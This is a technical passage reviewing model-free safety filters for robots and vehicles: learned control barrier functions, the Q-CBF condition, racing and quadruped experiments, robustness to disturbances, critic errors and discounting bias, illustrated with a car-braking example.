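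These counts say little about whether the filter's constraint is correct. Under the best action according to a, the first two terms of R cancel, so the program has a solution exactly when r + αV ≥ 0. The accuracy of a does not affect this. Suppose the network has learned a = +2 for the ordinary car. At 15 metres and 10 m/s the constraint is

2u − 10 + 5 ≥ 0, so u ≥ 2.5 m/s²,

which is perfectly feasible and makes the car accelerate towards the wall. The filter of Capone and colleagues behaves differently. There, uncertainty about L_g h tightens the constraint, and infeasibility can warn the designer that the data are insufficient.

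Only the filter's behaviour can provide evidence about the accuracy of a. Kim and Kim compared their filter with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, used alone, PPO with a penalty for expected failures, and PPO with a discriminating hyperplane. They also tested a version of their filter that intervenes only when V falls below 0.2. The tasks were moving an inverted double pendulum far from the centre, moving it fast, and making Hopper run. In their learning curves, PPO with the quadratic program reached higher rewards sooner and failed much less often than the alternatives. The learned filter does not depend on the reward, so the designer can use the same one for several tasks. But the system must explore to learn the filter, and training ends an episode whenever the system fails, so on a real machine a designer would have to expect failures before the filter works well.

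Kim and Kim never estimate f or g, but they still assume that the unknown dynamics are control-affine, because they need this to give R its linear form. Hopper violates the assumption because its velocity jumps when the foot hits the ground, yet the filter still worked well there. The filter would not work for the car that drives at a constant 10 m/s and sets only its direction φ. The car's distance to the wall changes at the rate −10 cos φ, which is the same for left and right turns. If the data contain equally many of both, the best linear fit has slope zero, so the constraint does not depend on the action and the filter cannot make the car turn.

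### Data, assumptions and guarantees

The methods differ in what the designer has to know and in what a solution of the program then means:

| What the designer learns | Data | Assumed in advance | Program | What follows if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f and g, treated as exact | transitions | control-affine dynamics | quadratic | no guarantee, since the estimates contain errors |
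| f and g with error bounds | measured dx/dt | control-affine dynamics, a valid h, a prior or a complexity limit | second-order cone | the barrier condition holds with a chosen probability |
| an unknown drift term | transitions | nominal f, exact g, a linear h | quadratic | invariance with a chosen probability |
| the error in dh/dt | measured dh/dt | a nominal model with the right relative degree, a valid h | quadratic | invariance if the learned remainder is exact |
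| V and its rate of change | transitions with margins | control-affine dynamics, known input limits | quadratic | each network converges while the other is fixed |

An engineer with a decent model and a valid barrier function has the least to learn, and can often keep the quadratic program by learning a drift term or a remainder. If the input matrix is also uncertain, a probabilistic guarantee generally requires the cone program, a safety margin at the edge of the set, and enough data to keep the program feasible. Gaussian processes can supply the error bounds, but the computation they require limits them to moderate amounts of data. Neural networks can use far more data, but the quadratic programs of Tayal and colleagues and of Kim and Kim contain no term for the networks' remaining errors.

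Methods that learn f and g also need a state whose rate of change can be measured or at least computed from successive measurements. The racing critic described earlier has no such state. Kim and Kim's rate network could in principle take the critic's input, because it compares only values before and after a step, but it would still have to describe the change in value as a linear function of the action. If pressing the accelerator beyond a certain point makes the gearbox shift down, the change in value may jump at that point, and no choice of a(x) and r(x) can reproduce the jump.

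## Testing actions with a learned state-action value instead

Unlike a linear constraint, a state-action value Q(x,u) can describe such a jump, because it takes the action as an input and need not be linear in it. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh and colleagues build a barrier filter on Q. The filter evaluates Q for a proposed action and compares the result with the value of the current state, without computing a derivative or predicting the next state.

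### The Q-CBF condition

With V as the barrier function, the discrete-time barrier condition is

V(F(x,u)) ≥ γV(x).

The left side requires a model, but it also appears in the state-action safety value,

Q(x,u) = min{ℓ(x), V(F(x,u))},

and a critic can learn this value without a model. Oh and colleagues therefore require

Q(x,u) ≥ γV(x),

which they call the Q-CBF condition.

On the safe set, where V(x) ≥ 0, the two conditions permit exactly the same actions. Q is never larger than V(F(x,u)), so an action that satisfies the Q-CBF condition also satisfies the barrier condition. For the converse, suppose that V(F(x,u)) ≥ γV(x). The safety value never exceeds the current margin and γ is below one, so

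ℓ(x) ≥ V(x) ≥ γV(x).

Both terms in the minimum are then at least γV(x), and so is Q.

At least one action always satisfies the condition, because the best action has Q(x,u) = V(x), and V(x) ≥ γV(x) since V(x) is nonnegative. Every permitted action leads to a state with value at least γV(x), which is also nonnegative, so the same argument applies at the next step. With an exact Q, the filter keeps the system in the largest safe set.

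Both proofs need V(x) ≥ 0, but the appendix of *Safety with Agency* states the two lemmas for all states. At 8 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the car has V = −2 m. With γ = 0.9, an action would need Q ≥ −1.8, but no action passes because even full braking achieves only −2. The equivalence between the Q condition and the barrier condition can also fail. If the car is one metre beyond the wall and coasting back out at 2 m/s, V rises from −1 to −0.8 m in 0.1 seconds. This satisfies the barrier condition, but Q is still −1 because it includes the current margin. The safety result still holds, since its proof only uses states in the safe set, but a programmer needs a separate rule for states with negative V, such as applying the best action. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh and colleagues restrict both lemmas and the filter to the safe set.

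For the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds,

Q(x,u) = min{15, 4 − 0.205u − 0.001u²},

and the threshold is 0.9 · 5 = 4.5. This gives u ≤ −2.47 m/s², the same bound as the discrete-time condition with a known next-state map. If the pedals are reversed, so that b = −1, V and its gradient stay the same, but

Q(x,u) = min{15, 4 + 0.205u − 0.001u²},

and the bound becomes u ≥ 2.47. The sign of the linear term is the information that V lacked. The critic learns it because every transition in the replay buffer pairs an action with its outcome. For the ordinary car, an action of +5 leads to a value of 2.95 m, and for the car with reversed pedals it leads to 5 m.

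Learning this information requires training data that covers combinations of states and actions, and a robot with twelve motors adds twelve inputs to the critic. Q also depends on the length of a time step. Coasting for 0.1 seconds reduces the car's stopping margin by one metre, but coasting for 0.05 seconds reduces it by only half a metre. Changing the control frequency therefore requires a new critic, whereas Lie derivatives do not depend on the frequency.

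### Searching for the nearest permitted action

The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to Q(x,u) ≥ γV(x).

This looks like the CBF-QP, but the constraint is generally not linear. For the braking car Q is at least concave in u, so the permitted actions form an interval. A neural network's output is generally not concave in its inputs, and the exact Q may not be either. Take again the car that drives at a constant 10 m/s and sets only its direction φ. It can turn parallel to the wall at any moment, so V = d, and at 5 metres a step of 0.1 seconds gives

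Q(x,φ) = min{5, 5 − cos φ}.

Q is lowest when the car drives straight at the wall and rises as the car turns away in either direction. With γ = 0.9, the car must again turn at least 60° to the left or right. Q represents this choice exactly, which Kim and Kim's linear rate network could not do, but the filter now has to search a set of allowed actions that is split into two separate pieces.

Oh and colleagues search only the straight line in action space between the driver's action and that of the fallback policy, which is the actor trained to maximise Q. Their filter places 2,000 candidates on this line, evaluates the critic for all of them at once on a graphics processor, and applies the permitted candidate closest to the driver's action. When they searched the whole action space with the critic alone, safety was unsatisfactory in practice, which they attribute to errors in the critic.

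For the braking car, this line contains the nearest permitted action, but in general it may not. Suppose the car that sets its direction is heading 10° to the right and the fallback policy would turn it 90° to the left. The line contains no sharper right turn, so the filter steers 60° to the left, a change of 70°. Steering 60° to the right would have changed the direction by only 50°.

### The choice of γ

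The retention factor determines how early the filter intervenes. The table shows the action that each filter applies when the car is moving at 10 m/s and the task action is +1 m/s²:

| Filter | 15 m from the wall | 11 m | 10.5 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking if Q(x,u_task) < 0 | +1 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Q-CBF, γ = 0 | +1 | 0 | −2.47 | −5 |
| Q-CBF, γ = 0.7 | +1 | −3.47 | −4.23 | −5 |
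| Q-CBF, γ = 0.9 | −2.47 | −4.49 | −4.74 | −5 |

All four filters keep the car safe if Q is exact. With γ = 0, the filter makes the smallest change that leaves the next state safe, but it intervenes late. A larger γ spreads the braking over a longer distance but also corrects actions that are not yet dangerous.

Oh and colleagues chose γ = 0.7 for their racing filter after trying it themselves. They then tested ten values between 0 and 0.9, with an automated driver racing for ten minutes at each. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's inputs more. The value 0.7 again came out best when they weighted three measures equally: the size of the changes, the smoothness of the inputs and the smoothness of the motion. At the simulator's 30 updates per second, this γ corresponds to a decay rate α of about 10.7 per second, so the filter intervenes much later than the example filter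 with α = 1.

### The racing study

In the main test of the Q-CBF filter, 83 people drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals. Each raced against a single, less powerful car, which encouraged overtaking. The Q-CBF filter assisted 29 people, a switching filter assisted 29, and 25 had no assistance. Everyone drove unassisted for five minutes, then with the assigned filter, if any, for ten minutes, then unassisted for another five. To detect any placebo effect, the experimenters told all participants before the middle session only that they might receive assistance.

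Both filters used the same critic. The switching filter let the driver's action through while V was positive and otherwise applied the fallback action.

| During the assisted session | Q-CBF filter | Switching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's inputs | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The size of a change is the length of the vector difference between the driver's and the filter's steering, throttle and brake inputs, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The Q-CBF filter intervened more often than the switching filter but made smaller changes. Drivers with the Q-CBF filter also reported more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than those with the switching filter. They were more satisfied than unassisted drivers too, but the two groups' ratings of control and smoothness did not differ significantly.

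The Q-CBF group also left the track significantly less often than the unassisted group and had fewer failures overall. It had fewer off-track incidents and collisions than the switching group, but these differences were not significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter is at least as robust as the switching filter. The averages support this, but a nonsignificant difference between two groups of 29 does not rule out that their filter is modestly less robust.

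The switching filter was also at a disadvantage because, by definition, it checks the value of the current state rather than the next one. At 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, such a filter would let the car accelerate at +1 m/s² because V is still 0.5 m, but after one 0.1-second step V would be −0.71 m. Updating 30 times per second shortens this delay, but a filter that checked Q for the driver's action would avoid it.

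Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Oh and colleagues had trained the critic with opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, because learning algorithms cannot control them in the simulator. They add that a filter prepared for an opponent who deliberately swerves into the car would make overtaking impossible. Lap times did not differ significantly either. In the last session, both groups that had driven with a filter slowed down again while the unassisted group kept improving. This difference was not significant, but it could mean the drivers had come to rely on the filter.

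### A fixed threshold

Researchers tested actions with learned critics before the Q-CBF condition existed. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, name two examples: a method from 2020 that learned a critic to predict the probability of a future failure and used it to constrain the policy, and Recovery RL, which added a separate policy for returning to safety. Their own filter lets the task action through if

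Q(x,u_task) > ε,

and otherwise applies the action with the highest Q. The threshold ε is a fixed number and does not depend on the value of the current state.

This Q is the discounted sum of future rewards that standard Q-learning estimates, rather than the smallest future margin, so a designer can use existing learning algorithms almost unchanged. The difficulty is choosing rewards that make the sum positive in safe states and negative in states where failure is unavoidable. Each step outside the failure set gives a reward between 0 and 1 that increases with the distance from failure. With a training discount ρ of 0.99, the discounted sum of these rewards cannot exceed 100. But a fixed penalty of 100 for a crash 200 steps ahead would be discounted to about 13, and the rewards collected before the crash could outweigh it.

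Sue and colleagues therefore let the penalty grow with the time step t at which the failure occurs:

penalty = 1/(ρᵗ(1−ρ)).

At step 200 the penalty is about 746, which is worth exactly 100 when discounted to the start of the episode. The penalty therefore always outweighs the rewards before it, and ε = 0 separates the safe states from those where failure is unavoidable. Episodes have a maximum length because the penalty would otherwise grow without limit.

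They prove that with an exact Q and ε = 0, the filter never leaves the safe set. In one step they assume that the reward turns negative as soon as the system enters a doomed state, but by their definition it stays positive until the crash. The result still holds because the later penalty outweighs those positive rewards.

A filter that compares a learned Q with a fixed threshold ε requires the designer to tune ε. Because ε is a threshold on a sum of rewards, it doesn't correspond directly to a distance in metres. The filter also overrides the task policy in safe states where no action's Q-value reaches ε. The Q-CBF threshold γV(x), by contrast, shrinks with the stopping margin.

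In simulation, Sue and colleagues tested a car with a limited turning rate whose shortest path to the goal ran through a forbidden disc. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds:

| Method | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without constraints | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Large penalty for failure in the task reward | −2.10 | 100% |
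| Lagrangian relaxation, which weights safety against reward | 2.84 | 100% |
| Filter with ε = 67.38 | 7.08 | 100% |

The filter achieved the highest return among the methods that were always safe, but this was only about 15% of the unconstrained return. The same filter was also tested with four policies that had not trained alongside it, including one that acted at random. Three were always safe, and the other was safe in 98.8% of episodes.

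They also used the filter to keep the bending angle of a real silicone limb below 30°. The limb bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. They first built a simulator from recorded data, since training on the limb itself would have been slow. The simulator's typical error was about 15°, half the permitted angle. The filter kept the real limb within the limit, but only with ε raised to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

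### State-action control barrier functions

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, start from a more general definition. In their convention, zero or less means safe. With the sign reversed to match the convention used here, a function W(x,u) is a state-action control barrier function for a set S if

- S is not empty and contains no failures,
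- in every state of S, some allowed action has W(x,u) ≥ 0, and
- from every state of S, any such action leads to another state of S.

A controller that only takes actions with W ≥ 0 therefore never leaves S. The definition does not say where W comes from, and the exact safety value Q is one example. Another is

W(x,u) = Q(x,u) − γV(x),

for which W ≥ 0 is the Q-CBF condition. So the Q-CBF filter is a special case of their definition.

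He and colleagues give three ways to learn such a function. Supervised learning is the simplest, and it suits a designer who already has a barrier function h but no model. For each recorded transition from x to x', the designer computes the label

min{ℓ(x), h(x')/γ},

and trains a network to predict this label from x and u. Suppose the car coasts from 15 metres at 10 m/s and h is V. The next value is 4 m, so with γ = 0.9 the label is 4.44. A designer who has only V can thus recover the missing effect of the action from recorded transitions, without estimating f or g.

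A designer without a barrier function can use a safe controller, such as an emergency braking system. Trajectories that avoid failure and end in a known safe region, such as a standstill in front of the wall, show which states the controller works from. The designer uses these trajectories and transitions with other actions to learn W together with a function that describes the safe set. He and colleagues can bound the effect of learning errors for both methods.

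Their third method is reinforcement learning on the undiscounted safety Bellman equation. They prove that every solution with a nonempty safe set is a valid state-action barrier function, and that the exact Q is the largest such solution. The smaller solution min{Q, 1} has the same safe set, but it gives stopping margins of 2 metres and 20 metres the same value. They therefore add a term to the training loss that favours larger values.

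Their controller also minimises a learned task cost subject to W(x,u) ≥ 0, rather than looking for the action closest to a given task action. They report that in simulations of vehicle control, it satisfied constraints and completed tasks better than model-based methods and reward shaping, which adds penalties for unsafe behaviour to the task reward.

Oh and colleagues describe their barrier filter as the first that is fully model-free, to the best of their knowledge. They describe a 2023 preprint on state-action control barrier functions by He and the same co-authors as concurrent work. They argue that its method treats safety over a finite horizon and enforces it like a smooth version of the switching filter, which corresponds to γ = 0, rather than like a barrier function.

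He and colleagues trace the state-action barrier function to their own earlier work, which they describe as model-based. They present learning without a model as a contribution of their 2025 paper. They also claim in that paper to be the first to propose direct data-driven safety filters, meaning filters learned from data without first identifying a model.

The preprint appeared more than a year before *Safety with Agency*, so He et al. have the better claim to the general concept. The specific condition Q(x,u) ≥ γV(x), which limits how fast the safety value may fall, comes from Oh et al. The reinforcement learning method in the 2025 paper has an infinite horizon, so their point about the finite horizon does not apply to it. Their point about enforcement still applies, because a threshold of zero on the exact Q only requires the next state to be safe.

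### Disturbances

Wind, a push or an error in the simulator can make an action less safe than the critic predicts. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh and colleagues add a disturbance w to the next-state map, which becomes F(x,u,w). The designer knows only that w lies in a bounded set. The safety value now assumes the worst disturbance at every step,

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(F(x,u,w))},

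and the robust Q-CBF condition is

min over w of Q(x,u,w) ≥ γV(x).

(Instead of γV, they allow any strictly increasing function of V that is zero at zero and never exceeds V.) The proof is the same as before, except that each inequality must hold for every w.

Suppose a tailwind can accelerate the car by up to 1 m/s². Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of only 4 m/s², so V = d − v²/8. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, V is 2.5 m instead of 5 m. With γ = 0.9, the filter requires u ≤ −3.98 m/s² instead of −2.47.

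To learn Q, Oh and colleagues train two policies against each other. The controller tries to raise Q, and the disturbance policy tries to lower it after seeing the controller's action. The disturbance policy learns faster so that it can keep up with changes in the controller. But it learns to exploit only the actions this controller takes, while a filter must evaluate any action the task policy proposes. They therefore train another disturbance policy against many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs. The filter uses this policy's output to evaluate Q instead of searching for the worst disturbance. If the policy doesn't output the worst disturbance, the filter overestimates how safe the action is.

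Their first test was an inverted pendulum that must not tilt more than 60° from upright, with limits on the motor and on the disturbing force. They compared the learned critic's safe set with those of two handmade barrier functions and with an accurate solution computed on a grid. The learned set nearly matched the grid solution and was much larger than the other two. By the pendulum's equation, the motor can stop the pendulum before it passes 60° if it swings through upright at up to about 3.0 radians per second. One handmade function allows only 0.98 there, because it assumes that the motor can never brake the pendulum harder than it can at 60°, where gravity pulls hardest. The other allows 0.5.

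Each of the three filters was tested in 20 runs that started near the edge of its safe set, with the worst disturbance computed numerically. All runs stayed safe, so the learned filter's advantage in this test was its larger safe set.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. The disturbance policy could push its torso at any point and in any direction with up to 50 newtons of force. A run failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs with the Q-CBF filter, 38% with a switching filter and 16% without a filter. The switching filter also alternated so often between walking and recovery that the robot hardly moved forward. Oh and colleagues attribute its poor safety to errors in the critic, which do more harm when a filter waits until the last moment to intervene.

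The difference is large, but the test favoured the Q-CBF filter because the disturbance policy that pushed the robot was the same one the filter used to predict the push. A different policy could be more dangerous. Even against the tested policy, 50 safe runs in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

### Reaching a target and staying there

A filter that only prevents failure may also keep a system from completing its task. For example, a robot that has to jump across a gap can avoid every fall by never jumping. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) extends the Q-CBF condition to tasks in which the system must reach a target safely and stay there from the moment it first enters.

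They use two values. The stay value V_S is the smallest margin, to failure or to the edge of the target, that will ever occur if the best actions follow. Suppose the car's target is the last two metres before the wall. While the car approaches the wall,

V_S = min{d − v²/10, 2 − d}.

At 1.5 m and 3 m/s this is 0.5 m, so the car can stop inside the target and stay there. At 4 m/s it is −0.1 m, so the car will hit the wall even though it has already reached the target.

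The reach value V_R is nonnegative where the system can reach a state with V_S ≥ 0 without failing, and without first entering the target in a state where it cannot stay. The filter then applies the Q-CBF condition in two phases:

Q_R(x,u) ≥ γV_R(x) while V_S(x) < 0, and
Q_S(x,u) ≥ γV_S(x) once V_S(x) ≥ 0.

Q_R and Q_S are the corresponding state-action values under the worst disturbance. Oh and colleagues prove that with exact values, a system that starts with V_R > 0 always remains able to complete the task. If the system enters the region where V_S ≥ 0, it stays there, but the filter does not force it to enter. If the car's task policy parks it at 15 metres, the car can still reach the target later, so the filter does not intervene.

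Outside this region, the theorem excludes states where V_R is exactly zero, and Oh and colleagues assume such states are negligible. With short time steps, V_R can come close to zero everywhere outside the target. Before the car enters the target, V_R cannot exceed its distance from the target's edge, and after it enters, V_S cannot exceed its distance inside. V_R is therefore at most half the distance the car travels in the step that crosses the edge. At 4 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, that limit is 0.2 m. Steps of 0.01 seconds would reduce it to 0.02 m, and a critic could easily get such a small value wrong.

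The experiments compared three filters that all use Q-CBF conditions but differ in the value they learn. The first task was a simulated race between one-tenth-scale cars. A car had to complete two laps and overtake as many opponents as possible, and an overtake counted only if the car kept the lead for five seconds. In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap while the disturbance policy pushed it with up to 30 newtons. Each filter completed 1,000 runs of each task.

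| Result | Avoid failure | Reach the target safely | Reach it safely and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races without a collision | 98.2% | 56.8% | 98.0% |
| Successful overtakes per race | 1.00 | 3.59 | 9.63 |
| Time for two laps | 111.40 s | 116.43 s | 97.37 s |
| Jumps without a failure | 85.6% | 63.4% | 86.9% |
| Robot reached the far side | 0.8% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Robot crossed, landed and stayed safe | 0.7% | 63.3% | 86.9% |

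The filter that only avoided failure kept the car behind slower opponents and the robot on its own side of the gap. The filter trained to reach the target safely, but not to stay there, often got the robot across, but the robot then fell on landing or soon afterwards. With the third filter, the robot succeeded in most runs. A real robot also crossed the gap and landed safely, although Oh and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware.

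The task policy in the jumping test was only a walking controller. The filter had to turn its commands into a crouch, a jump and a landing, so it supplied much of the skill the task required. For such a task, the designer has to train the filter to reach the target as well as to avoid failures, and a new target requires new critics.

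## Which guarantees are lost and what can restore part of them

The proofs for the Q-CBF filter show that a system that starts in the largest safe set never leaves it, but they assume exact values of V and Q, which a trained critic only approximates.

In *Safety with Agency*, Oh and colleagues make the guarantee conditional on the validity of the learned barrier function. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, they write that using a neural critic rules out relying directly on the theory. Errors in the critic account for part of the lost guarantee, but part would still be lost even if training worked perfectly.

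### Errors in the critic

Suppose the learned Q̂ differs from Q by at most ε in every state and for every action, and let V̂(x) be the maximum of Q̂(x,u) over u. Then V̂ is also within ε of V. If an action passes the learned test Q̂(x,u) ≥ γV̂(x), it follows that

V(F(x,u)) ≥ Q(x,u) ≥ Q̂(x,u) − ε ≥ γV̂(x) − ε ≥ γV(x) − (1+γ)ε.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 m, the last term is 0.19 m, so a step from a state with V below 0.21 m can leave the safe set. For example, the car at 10.2 m and 10 m/s has V = 0.2 m and must brake at 3.98 m/s² or more to keep V nonnegative. If the critic estimates V̂ = 0.1 m and overestimates Q by 0.1 m for slightly gentler braking, the filter accepts 3.93 m/s². V then falls to −0.01 m, and the car will overshoot by 1 cm even under full braking.

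A smaller γ widens the dangerous zone. With γ = 0.5 it reaches up to V = 0.3 m. With γ = 0 it contains every state in which one bad action can use up the whole stopping margin. This is consistent with the quadruped trials, where critic errors did the most harm to the filter that intervened only at the last moment.

The designer can repair the single step by tightening the test to

Q̂(x,u) ≥ γV̂(x) + (1+γ)ε.

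Every action that passes now satisfies V(F(x,u)) ≥ γV(x), as with exact values. But even the best action only reaches Q̂ = V̂, so a solution exists only where

V̂(x) ≥ (1+γ)ε/(1−γ),

which is 1.9 m in the example. Nor does a solution now ensure a solution at the next step. The test allows V to fall by a tenth, so a car with V = 2 m may have 1.8 m one step later, and then the program may have no solution.

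In that case the filter can still apply the action with the highest Q̂. The true Q of this action is at least V̂ − ε, and so at least V − 2ε. Each such step may therefore reduce the stopping margin by 0.2 m, so at ten steps per second a 2-metre margin could be gone in one second. A real critic will rarely err by the full ε in the worst direction at every step, but ε alone does not guarantee a smaller loss.

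He and colleagues obtain a guarantee for all future steps by giving up some distance to the failure set. They adapt input-to-state safety, a theory in which a bounded disturbance can push a system only a bounded distance out of its safe set. In their version the learning error takes the place of the disturbance. The designer has a valid barrier function h and trains a network Ŵ to approximate

W(x,u) = min{ℓ(x), h(F(x,u))/γ}

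with an error of at most ε. The filter then relaxes its constraint, where one might expect it to tighten it:

Ŵ(x,u) ≥ −(1+γ)ε/(1−γ).

He and colleagues prove that the program now always has a solution and that the system never leaves the set

h(x) ≥ −2γε/(1−γ).

The proof is short. In this set some action has W(x,u) ≥ h(x), so its Ŵ is at least h(x) − ε, which is enough to pass. Conversely, any action that passes has

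h(F(x,u)) ≥ γW(x,u) ≥ γ(Ŵ(x,u) − ε) ≥ −2γε/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 m, the filter relaxes its constraint by 1.9 m, and the system can end up 1.8 m outside the original set. The designer compensates by building h as if the wall stood 1.8 m closer. With γ = 0.5, a shift of 0.2 m would be enough. For functions learned from a safe controller, the relaxation is the same and the required shift is 2ε/(1−γ).

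This result requires more of h than the usual barrier condition does. In the strip where h is slightly negative, some action must make up a tenth of the deficit in every step. The car's V does not satisfy this, because full braking only holds V constant. For a related reason, He and colleagues exclude from their bounds critics trained by reinforcement learning, the method that assumes least about the system. In their formula, the safety value corresponds to γ = 1, where the bounds are infinite. They add that the undiscounted safety Bellman equation does not shrink errors from one update to the next, so the learning error could grow without limit.

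### A solution no longer shows that the state is safe

With known dynamics, a bad barrier function can show up as a program with no solution, as it did when the designer overestimated the car's brakes. In the Q-CBF condition, both sides come from the same critic, so wherever V̂(x) ≥ 0, the action with the highest Q̂ satisfies the condition because V̂(x) ≥ γV̂(x). This holds even if no action can keep the real system safe.

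Suppose the designer trains the critic in a simulator where fully pressing the brake pedal slows the car at 10 m/s², while the real car manages only 5 m/s². The critic learns V̂ = d − v²/20. At 9 metres and 10 m/s, V̂ is 4 m, although the true V is −1 m. With γ = 0.9, the filter requires an action with a Q̂ of at least 3.6 m, which pressing the pedal 59% of the way provides. The program therefore has a solution, but the real car slows at only 2.9 m/s² and will hit the wall.

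Each step also provides evidence about the critic's error. With exact values, V at the next state is never below Q(x,u), so if the critic errs by at most ε, V̂ at the next state can fall short of Q̂(x,u) by at most 2ε. In the example, Q̂(x,u) is at least 3.6 m, but V̂ at the next state is 3.30 m. The shortfall of at least 0.30 m shows that the critic's error exceeds 0.1 m somewhere, but by then the car can no longer stop in time. At 12 m, where it could still stop with 2 m to spare, the shortfall is 0.15 m, which an error of 0.1 m could explain.

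Comparing successive values also misses persistent errors. If V̂ is too high by the same amount at every step, the prediction and the next value agree. The filter can detect the error only when V̂ exceeds the measured margin, which the true V never does.

### Discounting makes the value too high

A perfectly trained critic would still learn a slightly different function from V, because its training target contains the discount ρ. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this discount to a 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues, who needed an update that shrinks errors. The discounted value satisfies

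V_ρ(x) = (1−ρ)ℓ(x) + ρ·min{ℓ(x), max over u of V_ρ(F(x,u))}.

At each step, this equation mixes in a fraction of the current margin. Since the current margin is never smaller than V, the discounted value is never below V, and it can be positive in a state from which failure is unavoidable.

At 9.7 metres and 10 m/s, the car will overshoot by 30 centimetres even with full braking. Its discounted value is still +0.25 m with ρ = 0.992 and steps of 0.1 seconds. Under full braking, this value falls to 0.18 m after one step and turns negative only after four, so the car counts as safe for 0.4 seconds even though it can no longer stop in time.

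The bias increases with the time until the smallest margin occurs, which for this car is the stopping time:

| Speed | Time to stop | Excess with ρ = 0.992 | Excess with ρ = 0.999 | Excess with ρ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1 s | 0.08 m | 0.01 m | 0.001 m |
| 10 m/s | 2 s | 0.55 m | 0.07 m | 0.007 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 s | 4.1 m | 0.55 m | 0.055 m |

He and colleagues learned safe sets for a simulated vehicle with and without a discount and found similar boundaries. The discount may have made little difference because the vehicle moved at no more than 1 m/s and could brake at 5 m/s², so it could stop within 0.2 seconds, or four time steps.

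The simplest remedy is to move ρ closer to one during training. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) notes that the discounted equation then converges to the exact one. However, this slows learning. An exact update multiplies the remaining error by at most ρ, which guarantees that the error halves within 87 updates when ρ = 0.992, but only within 6,932 when ρ = 0.9999.

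Another remedy keeps the discount and raises the threshold for calling a state safe. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, cap the margin at a number L, discount ℓ − L and add L back at the end. Their value is also never below V. They prove that in a doomed state it is at most

L(1 − e^(−λτ)),

where λ is the discount rate and τ is an upper limit on the time until the smallest margin occurs. A designer who counts only states above this threshold as safe therefore includes no doomed ones. The same threshold works for V_ρ, because each discounted step can add at most (1−ρ)L.

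If the car's margin is capped at 20 m and its speed is at most 10 m/s, the threshold is 2.97 m. This is much more than the actual bias, so a car parked 2.9 m from the wall would count as unsafe. Akametalu and colleagues tested two discount rates on a double integrator, and the smaller rate gave tighter bounds. The designer also needs to know τ to set their threshold, and finding τ may be difficult without a model.

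Other authors change the equation so that the sign of the value stays correct. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply the margin itself by a discount that decays with time. They present the theory for reaching a target and say that it carries over to avoiding failure. For the car this would give the largest achievable value of

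min over s of e^(−λs)ℓ(x(s)).

Multiplying a margin by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, so the value at 9.7 metres and 10 m/s is correctly negative, at about −0.26 m. The corresponding update provably shrinks errors, and the learned values closely matched numerical solutions for two small systems.

Over an infinite horizon, however, this value is of little use to a barrier filter. In a safe state with a bounded margin, e^(−λs)ℓ tends to zero, so the smallest discounted margin is zero no matter how far away the wall is. The Q-CBF condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every action that leads to another safe state, and even a tiny error in the critic can reverse the classification. Akametalu and colleagues considered discounting the margin directly but rejected it because it shrinks positive margins toward zero the later they occur. Choi and colleagues avoid the problem with a weight that grows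 over time, but the resulting update magnifies errors. Over a finite horizon, the discounted value remains positive in safe states.

The algorithm of El-Hajj and colleagues also computes its training targets by simulating known dynamics. They do not establish whether it converges when a neural network represents the value. The proof that exact updates shrink errors does not cover the error added by fitting a network after each update.

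A designer can also require the system to reach a target safely, rather than only avoid failure. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a conservative discount factor ρ, where 1−ρ can be read as the probability that an episode ends at the current step. An early end counts as success in the equation for avoiding failure if nothing has gone wrong yet, but in their equation only if the system is already at its target. They prove that the system can safely reach the target from every state with a favourable discounted value, and that the set of such states approaches the exact one as ρ approaches one.

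Discounting may exclude safe states. Suppose the car's target is any speed v below 0.5 m/s, with the target margin 0.5 − v. At 15 metres and 10 m/s the car can stop with 5 metres to spare, but with ρ = 0.992 the discounted value is about −0.3, so this safe state is excluded. Raising ρ to 0.9999 increases the value to about +0.49, so the state is included.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a state's value from a single reward, given when the system first reaches a base set safely. The reward is discounted more the later the system arrives, but this does not change which states have a positive value. If the base set contains all states in which the car is parked in front of the wall and each step is discounted by 0.992, the value at 10 m/s is 0.85 whether the car can stop with 5 metres to spare or 5 millimetres. The value is zero once the car can no longer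 stop in time. It therefore shows which states are safe, but a filter cannot use it to limit how fast the car approaches the edge of the safe set.

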